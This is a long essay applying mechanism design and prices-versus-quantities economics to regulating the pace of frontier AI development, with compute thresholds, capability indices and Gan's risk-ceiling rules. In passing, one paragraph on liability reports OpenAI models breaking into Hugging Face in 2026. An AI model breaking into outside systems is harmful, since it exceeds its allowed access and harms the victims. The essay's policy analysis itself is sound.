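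Leonid Hurwicz made it possible to analyse Hayek's argument formally. In papers of 1960 and 1972, he described every economic system, whether a market or a planning bureau, as a mechanism in which participants send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. A mechanism is informationally decentralised if each participant can work out what to send using only its own private information and the messages it has received. Economists can then compare mechanisms by how much participants have to communicate and by whether anyone gains from sending a false message. The 1972 paper showed that the incentive to send false messages is a serious problem even for markets. In an ordinary trading economy with few participants, no informationally decentralised mechanism that people join voluntarily can both make honesty everyone's best policy and always reach an efficient result.

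An informationally decentralised mechanism can still have a central decision-maker. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, the auctioneer alone decides the outcome, but sees only one number from each bidder, not the business plans behind it.

### The case for reporting everything to the centre

A theorem called the revelation principle seems to settle the matter in the centre's favour. Allan Gibbard proved a version of it in 1973, and Roger Myerson and others soon generalised it. According to the theorem, a centre can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism, however decentralised, by asking all participants for their private information and applying a fixed rule to the answers. Honest answers are then an equilibrium.

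In the proof, the centre promises to act for each developer exactly as that developer would have acted in the original mechanism if the facts it reports were true. A developer that lies only gets the centre to play a different strategy on its behalf, which it could have played itself in the original mechanism and, by assumption, would have gained nothing from. So a centre can use a questionnaire to achieve whatever developers can achieve through bargaining, auctions or mutual agreements, and it may find something better.

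To get honest reports, the centre has to let developers keep whatever they would have gained from their private information. Even then, honest reporting may be only one of several equilibria, and developers may settle on another.

The principle rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that communication takes no time or effort. Anthropic alone runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, tasks in which a model earns a score for good results, and an error in scoring just one can make a model behave worse. (These details come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of Anthropic's December 2026 disclosures.) A full report of the company's private information would have to describe every environment, and the centre would have to understand the description before it went out of date.

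The other assumption is that the centre can commit to its rule. A developer that truthfully reports that it could slow down without losing much has to trust the centre not to use that report against it next year. Soviet factory managers had good reason to distrust their planners. A factory that beat its target could expect a higher one, so managers hid how much they could produce, a problem economists call the ratchet effect.

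Developers also need to trust the centre with secrets. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers, and then redacted much of the published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might have given others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). An international body with staff from rival states would find it even harder to reassure a developer about leaks.

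### Paying one developer to slow down

A central body can sometimes manage with much less information if it has money. Suppose a regulator considers the danger acceptable as long as one of two developers, A and B, slows down for a year. Slowing down would cost A $3 billion and B $5 billion, and each knows only its own cost. If the regulator simply asks which of them would lose less, each has a reason to exaggerate its cost.

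A second-price procurement removes that reason by making honesty each developer's best choice, whatever the other does. It reverses a type of auction that William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Each developer names the compensation it would need, and the one that asks for less slows down and receives the amount the other asked for. If both are honest, A slows down and receives 5, a gain of 2. A can't raise the payment by asking for more, because B's figure sets it, and if A asks for more than 5 it loses the deal. B could win only by asking for less than 3, and it would then receive 3 for a slowdown that costs it 5.

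By asking each developer for one number, the regulator has found the cheaper one. But it pays 5 for something that costs 3, and someone else has to provide the money. If the regulator bills B, B will regret having been honest, because it could have asked for 3.5, still left the slowdown to A, and paid only 3.5. If taxpayers pay instead, they give billions to a company for not racing, and new companies may start racing in the hope of a similar payment.

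### Bargains without outside money

Developers could try to do without a subsidy by paying each other. Suppose that A is free to race and B would pay it to slow down. Only A knows what slowing down would cost it, and only B knows what A's slowdown would be worth to B. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite analysed this kind of bargain in 1983, for a seller and a buyer of a single object. Their theorem assumes that:

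- the two amounts are statistically independent, and each can fall anywhere within a known range;
- the ranges overlap, so that nobody can be sure in advance whether the deal is worth making;
- both parties care only about their expected gain in money.

Under these conditions, no mechanism can have all four of these properties: honest reports are an equilibrium, both parties join willingly once they know their own amounts, no outsider adds money, and A slows down exactly when slowing down is worth more to B than it costs A.

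The shortfall can be modest. If both amounts are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, slowing down is worthwhile in half of cases. The best mechanism without a subsidy produces a slowdown only when B's benefit exceeds A's cost by at least a quarter, which happens in 28 percent of cases. It still captures 84 percent of the possible gain because the deals it misses are the least valuable ones. To secure the rest, an outsider would have to contribute an average of a sixth of a unit per bargain, which equals the average gain per bargain if every worthwhile slowdown took place.

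The theorem covers every voluntary mechanism, including one that an international agency designs and runs, so it doesn't favour private bargaining over central direction or the reverse. An authority can avoid the theorem's limits only if it contributes money or has the power to compel. The theorem also doesn't apply when everyone knows that the slowdown is worth more than it costs, because a fixed price between the range of possible costs and the range of possible values will then work. Many people who fear a catastrophe believe this is the case, but the developers would have to believe it too.

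The theorem is too optimistic for AI in another respect, because it considers only one beneficiary. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when many parties would share a benefit and each can refuse to pay, the chance of an agreement can fall towards zero as their number grows, even if the total benefit almost certainly exceeds the cost. This happens because each party has a reason to understate what the benefit is worth to it. Five companies might manage to agree, but nearly two hundred states, each deciding what a slower race is worth to it, would have much more trouble.

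A small amount of compulsion can replace the outside money. Suppose again that slowing down would cost A 3 and B 5, and that the law requires one of them to slow down, with a coin toss deciding which unless they agree otherwise. A then expects to lose 1.5 and B 2.5. They could instead agree that each will name a figure, and that the developer with the lower figure will slow down and receive half the average of the two figures from the other. If both believe that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, then in equilibrium A names 3.33 and B names 4.67. Neither figure is the developer's true cost, but A's is still lower, so A slows down and receives 2 from B. A loses 1 and B loses 2, which is less than each would expect to lose with the coin toss, and taxpayers pay nothing.

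Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer proved the general result in 1987, for partners with equal shares who want to dissolve a business. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's case, A starts with an undisputed right to race, whereas here both developers start with the same liability. Each might therefore end up paying or receiving money, which weakens the temptation to misstate its cost.

### Reports that favour the reporter

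A regulator that can't make payments has to rely on what developers tell it. Ricardo Alonso, Wouter Dessein and Niko Matouschek study this problem in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008). In their model, a firm has two divisions, and only a division's own manager knows its local conditions, *θ*. A division loses (*d* − *θ*)² when its decision *d* doesn't suit those conditions and *δ*(*d*₁ − *d*₂)² when the two decisions differ, so *δ* measures the need for coordination. Under centralisation, the managers report to headquarters, which makes both decisions to maximise total profit. Under decentralisation, the managers talk to each other and then decide separately. In both cases, nobody can check a report or punish a false one.

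In the case of pacing, the divisions are developers, *d* is each developer's speed, and *θ* is the speed that would suit it best, measured from the average. Headquarters pulls the two speeds towards each other. A developer that wants to go fast expects this, so it asks to go faster still. If *δ* is 1 and the developer cares only about its own profit, it would like headquarters to believe that its *θ* is 1.5 times the true value. Headquarters knows this but can't correct for it by dividing the developer's figure by 1.5, because the developer would then inflate the figure further. In equilibrium, headquarters learns only a rough category, such as "somewhat fast" or "very fast".

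| Need for coordination (*δ*) | Exaggeration towards headquarters | Exaggeration towards the other developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 12 times |
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 10 | 1.9 times | 2.1 times |

As coordination becomes more important, developers report less accurately to the centre and more accurately to each other, because each increasingly wants the other to know what it will do. The reports to the centre are always the more accurate of the two, but the gap shrinks. Developers that decide separately also act on exact knowledge of their own situations, which no report can give the centre. Alonso and colleagues therefore find that decentralisation can be better however important coordination is, provided that each division's manager cares almost as much about the other division as about their own.

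Frontier developers don't meet that condition on speed. If both care only about themselves, total losses are 8 percent lower under centralisation at *δ* = 1, but 5 percent lower under decentralisation at *δ* = 0.1. The model therefore supports setting the pace of the frontier centrally, because the rivalry there is strong and each developer's choice matters a great deal to the others. It supports separate decisions where developers can differ without much harm, such as in how they organise their own safety research. But headquarters in the model has no interests of its own, so the model overstates how well a real central body would do.

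Reports are more reliable when lying can be punished. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date. Yet it accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

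Such penalties don't help much against a developer that misleads without saying anything false. If a rule limits the computing power that companies may use to improve capabilities, they will want to label as much of their work as they can as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that still works when companies adjust or relabel their activities to escape it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. This makes the centre's job easier, but it may also restrict safety work that looks too much like capabilities research.

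### What regulators cannot see from outside

Regulators would most like to know how capable the unreleased models are, and these can be far ahead of the public ones. Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 included scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Its best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. An internal model from November scored 186.3, 机器之心 reports. A regulator who tested only released models would have missed this 6.9-point gap, which is larger than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

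Outsiders know even less about how fast AI is speeding up AI research. Only direct evidence from inside the companies can show this; public benchmarks cannot, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges. The benchmarks are also nearing their limits. METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, was near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. A later update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

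METR's access to Anthropic shows how much inside information can change an assessment of AI progress. METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's report, notes that someone who saw only public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, an interpretation that the internal models' scores rule out.

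Even good access did not settle what caused the acceleration. METR attributed about 80 percent of it to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, using a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 and labour includes the work of AI systems. If AI doubles the labour, progress rises by 46 percent. If the company also doubles the computing power for experiments, progress doubles. An observer who sees progress double without knowing how much computing power went into research can easily overestimate AI's contribution. The split matters to a regulator because limiting computing power for research would slow a developer more if that computing power has been driving the acceleration.

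### What a compute threshold can still do

Measuring training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, once seemed like a way to avoid these problems. A regulator can count operations without understanding the model, and a large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define frontier models. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites the "Hayekian point" that regulators often lack the information they need, but still uses a compute threshold to choose which models independent testers would have to examine.

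On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer, and that outsiders had typically overestimated the figures. Kaplan (2026) explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this was because better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains than larger training runs have. Some of the models below 10²⁶ had advanced the frontier when they came out. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer with no limit on its internal research might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

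A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), shows how a careful outsider went wrong. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, equivalent to some 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the guess to 25,000 chips' worth and assumed a more precise number format, in which each chip performs about half as many operations per second. Together, the two changes divide the estimate by four. The number format also matters for the law, because it can determine whether the same chips running for the same time exceed a threshold. Nesov also pointed out that Anthropic said "most", not "all", so its largest models may still exceed 10²⁶.

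A fixed compute threshold would become outdated even if regulators could measure compute perfectly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year. Anthropic has been asking lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. That would make up for about fifteen months of progress. Lawmakers would then have to lower it again, and each reduction would bring in more models of little interest.

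Anthropic has an interest in the figures it reported, because it had gone public two weeks earlier and stood to gain from looking efficient. But the disclosure also supports a rule that would burden Anthropic more than most companies. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, McCandlish expects the lower threshold to catch more additional models at Anthropic than at other companies, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. A report that goes against the reporter's interest deserves more trust than one that serves it, and this disclosure does both.

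The disclosure also weakens plans that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. The LessWrong discussion began with the worry that if frontier models need so little compute, a secret project could hide more easily. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that matching Claude Fable 5 would take about 10²⁶ operations even with the newest methods.

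Computing power remains a useful signal of who is at the frontier, if regulators count what a company uses for all its research and not just its largest training run. A threshold on that total would apply to Anthropic however small its individual runs became. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Outsiders can estimate a company's total with some difficulty, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) has to separate the computing power each developer uses from what it owns, since Anthropic, for example, rents some of its capacity from Google.

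### Capability measures that a developer can distort

If compute is too poor a guide to capability, a regulator could measure capability directly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers compare pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures to start the comparison, and accepted that this would help competitors see where OpenAI stands. Mint's *Explained* lists the weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. For example, developers use different test data, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so small reductions near that minimum may conceal large gains in intelligence.

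Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index while o3 scored 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model.

Loss is also easy to distort. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. The finished model would be just as good, and customers don't pay for low loss. To look worse on a capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

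The Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where a step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase as one from 85 to 100. A regulator can use such a scale to rank models, but should be wary of using it to measure how fast they are improving.

Kaplan's argument about cost is also strongest for models on sale. An unreleased model has no customers, so a developer could make it look weak in tests, or delay testing it, without losing sales. Unreleased models do the most to speed up research inside the companies, and a regulator can rely on their scores only if outsiders with access to the models run the tests.

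## What a rule should fix when the returns to safety work are unknown

Even a regulator with trustworthy scores for every unreleased model would have to write its rule before knowing how much danger a month of safety research removes or what a month of delay costs a developer. It can limit the speed of development, charge for speed, or cap the danger. Each kind of rule holds one thing fixed, and that choice determines whether the regulator's mistakes lead to extra cost, delay or risk.

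### A price or a limit

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares two ways for a central authority to control an activity. It can require a certain amount, or it can set a price and let producers choose the amount. For pacing, the amount is the number of months developers delay a new level of capability. A regulator can require a certain delay, or it can tax each month by which the new level arrives early and let developers decide how long to wait.

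If the regulator knew the costs and benefits of delay exactly, the choice wouldn't matter, because for every delay there is a tax that produces it. Weitzman also denied that prices need less information, since finding the right price takes the same knowledge as finding the right amount. The two instruments differ only because regulators make mistakes. The expected advantage of the price over the limit is

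Δ = *σ*²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²)

where:

- Δ is the expected net benefit under the best price minus the expected net benefit under the best limit, so a positive number favours the price;
- *σ*² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, which here is the cost of one more month of delay;
- *C*″ is the amount by which that marginal cost rises with each further month;
- *B*″ is the amount by which the marginal benefit changes with each further month, a negative number because each month of delay helps less than the one before.

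A tax is better than a limit when the marginal cost of delay rises faster than its marginal benefit falls. Suppose the regulator's best guess is a delay of six months, when another month would cost developers $10 billion and benefit society by the same amount. The true marginal cost is equally likely to be $2 billion higher or lower, so *σ*² is 4. Marginal cost rises by $2 billion with each month of delay, so *C*″ is 2. A limit produces six months of delay in either case. A tax of $10 billion a month produces five months if costs are high and seven if they are low.

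| $ billion, compared with a six-month limit | Benefits nearly flat (*B*″ = −1) | Benefits steep (*B*″ = −6) |
|---|---|---|
| Costs are high, developers wait five months | Save 11, lose 10.5 in benefits | Save 11, lose 13 in benefits |
| Costs are low, developers wait seven months | Spend 9, gain 9.5 in benefits | Spend 9, gain 7 in benefits |
| Advantage of the tax (Δ) | +0.5 | −2 |

When benefits are nearly flat, the exact length of the delay matters little, and it is better to let developers wait longer when waiting is easier for them. If benefits are steep, the harm from a delay one month too short outweighs the saving. Weitzman's extreme example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them is inefficient, but offering a price might bring too few planes. Pacing would resemble the rescue if safety researchers needed some minimum time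 to make the next generation of models safe.

A price is more attractive when there are several developers, because those with lower costs of waiting will wait longer. If their costs are unrelated, the *B*″ term is divided by the number of developers, and in the steep case above the tax does as well as the limit with three developers and better with four. But frontier developers use similar chips and methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together, which removes most of this gain. The gain also requires that one developer's delay make up for another's haste, which it can't do if the danger depends on whoever is furthest ahead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

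The formula does not include uncertainty about benefits. Pizer and Prest point out that a regulator that misjudges the danger does equally badly with either instrument, unless its errors about benefits are correlated with its errors about costs. In AI they probably are. If AI speeds up research more than expected, waiting costs a developer more and going ahead is also more dangerous, so a tax produces the shortest delay when a long one is most needed. In the flat case, the tax loses its whole advantage if the marginal benefit moves by $0.5 billion in the same direction whenever the marginal cost moves by $2 billion.

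### Taxes, compute charges and liability

A tax fixes the marginal cost of compliance and leaves the amount of compliance uncertain, while a quota does the reverse, as Pizer (1997) noted about carbon emissions in *Prices vs Quantities Revisited*. Under a speed limit on AI development, developers still choose how to organise their work, but not how fast the frontier moves. A tax on speed lets them choose both, so only the price is set centrally.

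To tax speed directly, the authority would have to measure capability, which is difficult. A charge on computing power is easier to collect. But developers also use chips to serve customers and do safety research, so a charge on all computing power would discourage those uses too. A charge on capability research alone would require inspectors who can distinguish it from other uses. The AI Futures Project lists taxes and subsidies among the possible instruments for pacing but doesn't develop them.

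Liability charges developers for the harm they cause rather than for their speed, and leaves them the most freedom. Each developer estimates how likely its models are to do damage and takes care accordingly, so one that thinks catastrophe is nearly impossible will hardly slow down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a result by Guerreiro and colleagues that taxes also fall short when developers' beliefs about the risk differ. Liability is also limited by what a developer can pay. A company worth $1 trillion that puts $20 trillion at risk can cover at most a twentieth of the damage.

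Liability works better for accidents that society survives, but it requires somebody to sue. Readers who replied to the AI Futures Project's proposals disagreed about who should be liable. One wanted users to bear all liability and developers none, and another answered that AI systems can already act as their own users. A further reply noted that Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into in July 2026, has since agreed to sell itself to Nvidia and so may never bring a case. Mandatory insurance would not depend on a victim's willingness to sue. Trout, Kvist and Dattani have proposed a mutual insurer, owned by the laboratories, that would enforce safety standards on them. Like a tax, insurance collects money before an accident, so the insurer has to estimate the danger as a regulator would.

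### Where the formula fails

Weitzman derived the formula for small errors about marginal cost, so that he could approximate the true costs and benefits near the best amount with smooth curves. A regulator of AI could make much larger errors, and the benefits of delay may change abruptly at some point. Weitzman also assumed that society has to live with a badly chosen instrument only until the regulator revises it, but after an irreversible catastrophe it would be too late to do so. This is as much a reason to worry about a limit set too loosely as about a tax set too low.

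The formula also requires probabilities. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, drops that requirement for carbon emissions and judges each policy by its worst case. If the regulator knows only which cost curves are possible, the best limit is always at least as good as the best tax, and it is strictly better when nobody knows how steeply marginal costs rise. Suppose one possible cost curve lies above all the others. Under any tax, polluters with that curve would choose some amount of reduction. A limit requiring the same reduction would have a worst case no worse than the tax's, so the best limit must do at least as well. A regulator that also judges policies by their worst case would prefer limits for AI as well, but this argument gives no reason to prefer them if the regulator is willing to rely on probabilities.

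Climate economists tend to favour taxes over limits on emissions. Warming depends on the accumulated stock of gas, so one year's emissions change the damage very little, and each extra tonne cut that year brings nearly the same benefit. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, calculate that a price brings several times the expected net benefits of a limit for greenhouse gases. The danger from AI may be spread much less evenly over time. In Gan's pacing scenario, three quarters of it falls in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. A tax might therefore do little harm early on, when losing a month reduces safety only slightly, but be a bad choice near the end.

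A rule can also combine the two. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* finds that a strict emissions target does much better if polluters can exceed it by paying a high trigger price. For AI, a trigger price would let the developer with the most money pay to exceed the limit. That could be tolerable for a precautionary limit in the early stages, but not for one that marks the edge of what researchers can control.

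A tax and a speed limit both act on speed, but the danger also depends on how much safety research achieves in the time a slower pace allows, so fixing the speed exactly would still leave the danger uncertain. A regulator could instead try to hold the danger at a fixed level.

### Four proposals and six rules

The AI Futures Project published proposals of both kinds in August 2026, as options for the US government to apply to American companies. It would start with the simplest:

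1. Pause all improvement of frontier models, for example by requiring companies to use 100 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers.
2. Set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research.
3. Allow companies to use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months ago.
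4. Cap the risk that each company may run, for example at 1 percent existential risk a month, on the judgement of outside assessors with the access of employees.

The group would choose the minimum shares or the restriction to older models, but not both. It considers the risk cap ideal, because only a cap rewards a company for making its systems safer without slowing down, for example by using a less efficient design that people can monitor more easily. It also concedes that 1 percent is an enormous risk. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

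In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) turns these options into six rules and asks what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each.

| Rule | What the developer must do | What the regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Give minimum shares to customers and safety research | How the developer classifies its computing power, and the published safety research |
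| Pause, all to customers | Stop capability and safety research | That no computing power trains or improves models |
| Pause with safety work | Move capability research's share into safety research | That capability research has stopped and the freed share really goes to safety |
| Older models for research | Use only models of a certain age for capability research | Which model does the research |
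| Safety floor | Move computing power from customers to safety research | The same as for compute floors |
| Risk ceiling | Slow down whenever the monthly hazard would exceed a cap | The hazard itself, as outside assessors estimate it |

An inspector can check the first five rules by watching what a developer does. Only the risk ceiling requires measuring danger, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

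### Fixing dates or fixing danger

The first five rules also fix when each level of capability arrives, because the frontier in Gan's model advances according to how much computing power goes into capability research and which AI model does it. If safety research turns out to be weak, the dates stay the same and the danger is higher than the regulator hoped. A risk ceiling instead holds the monthly hazard fixed, so weak safety research leads to a longer delay.

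Gan sets each rule to cause about a year of delay, except the safety floor, which causes none. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off that chance, and a minus sign means the rule raises it.

| Rule | Safety research as productive as Gan's baseline | A quarter as productive | More productive as computing power grows |
|---|---|---|---|
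| Compute floors | 59 | 15 | 71 |
| Pause with safety work | 55 | 21 | 68 |
| Safety floor | 29 | 7 | 44 |
| Pause, all to customers | 12 | 6 | 17 |
| Risk ceiling | 11 | −25 | 74 |
| Older models for research | 7 | −12 | 36 |

The rule that the AI Futures Project considers ideal, a ceiling on hazard, is the best of the six in one column and the worst in another. In Gan's version, development runs at full speed until the hazard reaches the ceiling, and only then does the developer slow down and move the freed computing power into safety research. If safety research is weak, the developer spends many months just below the ceiling with a dangerous model in use, which can create more total danger than passing through quickly. Rules that move computing power into safety research early do well in every column. A developer could also stay under a ceiling by starting safety work sooner, so the poor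 results are partly due to how Gan's version has the developer comply.

A ceiling fixed in advance can also require a much longer delay than the regulator intended. Meeting the ceiling in Gan's baseline takes a year of delay. If safety work is half as productive as in the baseline, it takes 25 months. If safety work is a quarter as productive, it takes 52 months, and a rival would have caught up long before then.

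### Can a regulator promise both?

Governments want to promise a ceiling and a deadline together, because they fear both catastrophe and losing the lead. The AI Futures Project puts America's raw lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it would have nobody to follow. Gan therefore sets a 12-month deadline, and applies it at every capability level because a rival could overtake at any of them.

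Whether both promises can hold depends on how productive safety research is. Gan's arithmetic takes four steps:

1. With no safety research at all, the most capable model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the three companies together, or about 1.6 percent for each. The hazard has to fall by a factor of 57, which takes about 5.8 halvings.
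2. At the usual 5 percent of computing power, a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of the hazard of every later model. Using all the computing power multiplies the effort by 20 but the rate of learning by only 2.74, because half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and the rest has diminishing returns. At that top rate, one halving takes 2.9 months.
3. The 5.8 halvings therefore take at least 17.2 months.
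4. The full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30. If safety research is only a fraction *a* as productive as assumed, the work takes 17.2/*a* months, which fits into 30 only if *a* is at least 0.57.

If a regulator can't rule out a productivity of one half, at which the work would take more than 34 months, no rule lets it honestly promise both. Slowing down or reordering the research doesn't help. The condition is also generous, because a developer that put all its computing power into safety for the whole period would never build the model.

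The total risk can be high even if the monthly hazard never exceeds the ceiling. A hazard of 0.0492 in each of 30 months adds up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The AI Futures Project's 1 percent a month has a similar problem. Three companies at that level would together reach the project's target of 40 percent in about 17 months. To stay within the target for 30 months, they would have to average nearer 0.6 percent each. A budget for the total hazard would limit the probability directly, but it would face the same deadline.

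### Learning first, then catching up

Gan keeps both promises with a plan called learn-then-replay. For the first year, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research, and its models do not advance. Gan assumes that the developer's computing power quadruples in that year. The developer can then follow the full-speed schedule exactly a year late, using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and keep the other seven eighths on safety research.

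The plan needs about one more halving than the minimum above, because training each stronger model is itself dangerous and, at full pace, doubles the hazard at the end. The plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the baseline. At that threshold, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. At baseline productivity, the plan lowers the chance to 2 percent. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the baseline, nobody knows whether some other plan would work.

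Customers get nothing for 30 months. Over five years they lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have had. The loss is this small only because most of that value comes in the later years, when models are better and chips more plentiful. Better evidence about safety research would reduce the loss. A regulator that could rule out any productivity below the baseline could shorten the learning phase to 7.5 months and then leave 39 percent of computing power for customers. They would lose about half of the first two years' services but only 4.1 percent over five years, and the remaining risk at the baseline productivity would be 8 percent instead of 2 percent.

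The weakest assumption is that computing power keeps doubling under any rule. A company with no paying customers for two and a half years would struggle to finance that growth, and without that growth, catching up would take a much larger share of the chips. Governments or investors would have to pay in the meantime.

Milder plans avoid this problem. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan considers a rule that takes the extra computing power for safety only from customers, and takes more of it early on. The rule delays no capability, reduces customers' services by 11.5 percent during the takeoff, and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power depends on what happens after the takeoff. If capability research no longer needs its chips and they can all serve customers immediately,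 customers lose more from delay than from giving up the computing power themselves. If customers would end up with less than about 64 percent of all computing power, they lose less when it is taken from capability research.

A regulator also loses little by committing to constant shares before it knows how productive safety research is, as long as safety work doesn't advance capability as a side effect. If it does, the rules the regulator can reasonably adopt change once it learns how large that effect is.

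### If the judgements are wrong

Like Gan's race model, this scenario takes its main inputs from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The group said it was highly uncertain about both how fast takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make AI safe. Gan again derives the baseline productivity from the assumption that a year's pause at the start would leave a 40 percent risk, so it isn't a measurement either.

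The next table gives the productivity each promise would need under other assumptions, as a multiple of the baseline in each case. The row for a six-month lead applies Gan's equations to a shorter deadline, and the other rows are Gan's own results.

| Assumption | Minimum for any rule | Enough for learn-then-replay |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's scenario | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Takeoff takes 36 months at full speed | 0.50 | 0.59 |
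| Rival catches up in 6 months | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Safety research becomes three times as productive by the end | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Half of early safety knowledge does not carry over to the final models | 0.49 | 1.07 |

A shorter lead does the clearest harm. If early knowledge fades, learn-then-replay fails even at the baseline productivity, and the range in which nobody knows whether a plan exists becomes very wide. A slower takeoff makes the promises easier to keep but harms customers more, because they wait 48 months and lose 43 percent of five years' services.

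Lowering the 75 percent estimate of the chance of catastrophe at full speed would not change the minimum productivity. Gan chooses the ceiling so that keeping it takes exactly a year, so a lower estimate makes the ceiling proportionally stricter. If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 while the chance of catastrophe was only 25 percent, the final hazard would be about 12 times the ceiling instead of 57, and a productivity of 0.35 could be enough.

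### When to use the delay

The AI Futures Project objects to its own compute floors mainly because they slow development at the wrong time. Reserving a constant share of compute adds most of the extra months while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have those months late in the takeoff, when going too fast is more dangerous and smarter AI systems could help with the safety research. It has the same objection to restricting companies to older models, although it forecasts that this rule would slow progress more at the higher levels than compute floors would.

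Gan's results mostly favour early delay. In Gan's scenario, pausing for 12 months at the start to do safety work, then following the full-speed schedule, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. What researchers learn early protects every later model, and waiting is safer while the model in use is weak. Even a short pause increases the overall danger if it begins after about month 16, because a dangerous model is already running by then and little of the takeoff is left to protect.

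The disagreement depends on how safety knowledge accumulates. In Gan's model, an immediate pause is still best even if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff. If half of early knowledge also becomes useless for the final models, the best time to pause is about month nine. Pausing then leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for pausing at the start. The AI Futures Project's case for a late delay therefore depends on both cleverer assistants making research much more productive and researchers losing much of what they learned on weaker models. Neither is implausible, but a three-point difference is small compared with the benefit of pausing at all.

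If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make catastrophe more likely. Compute floors raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points and the restriction to older models raises it by about 17, because developers spend longer with dangerous models in use. A year's pause at the start still lowers the chance by nearly 5 points, because the developer resumes with more chips and passes through the dangerous levels faster. That result assumes that faster progress doesn't make each step more dangerous, and many people fear that it would. The AI Futures Project warns that chips left idle under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended, and Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* adds that unused software techniques would pile up in the same way.

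### Objections to the proposals

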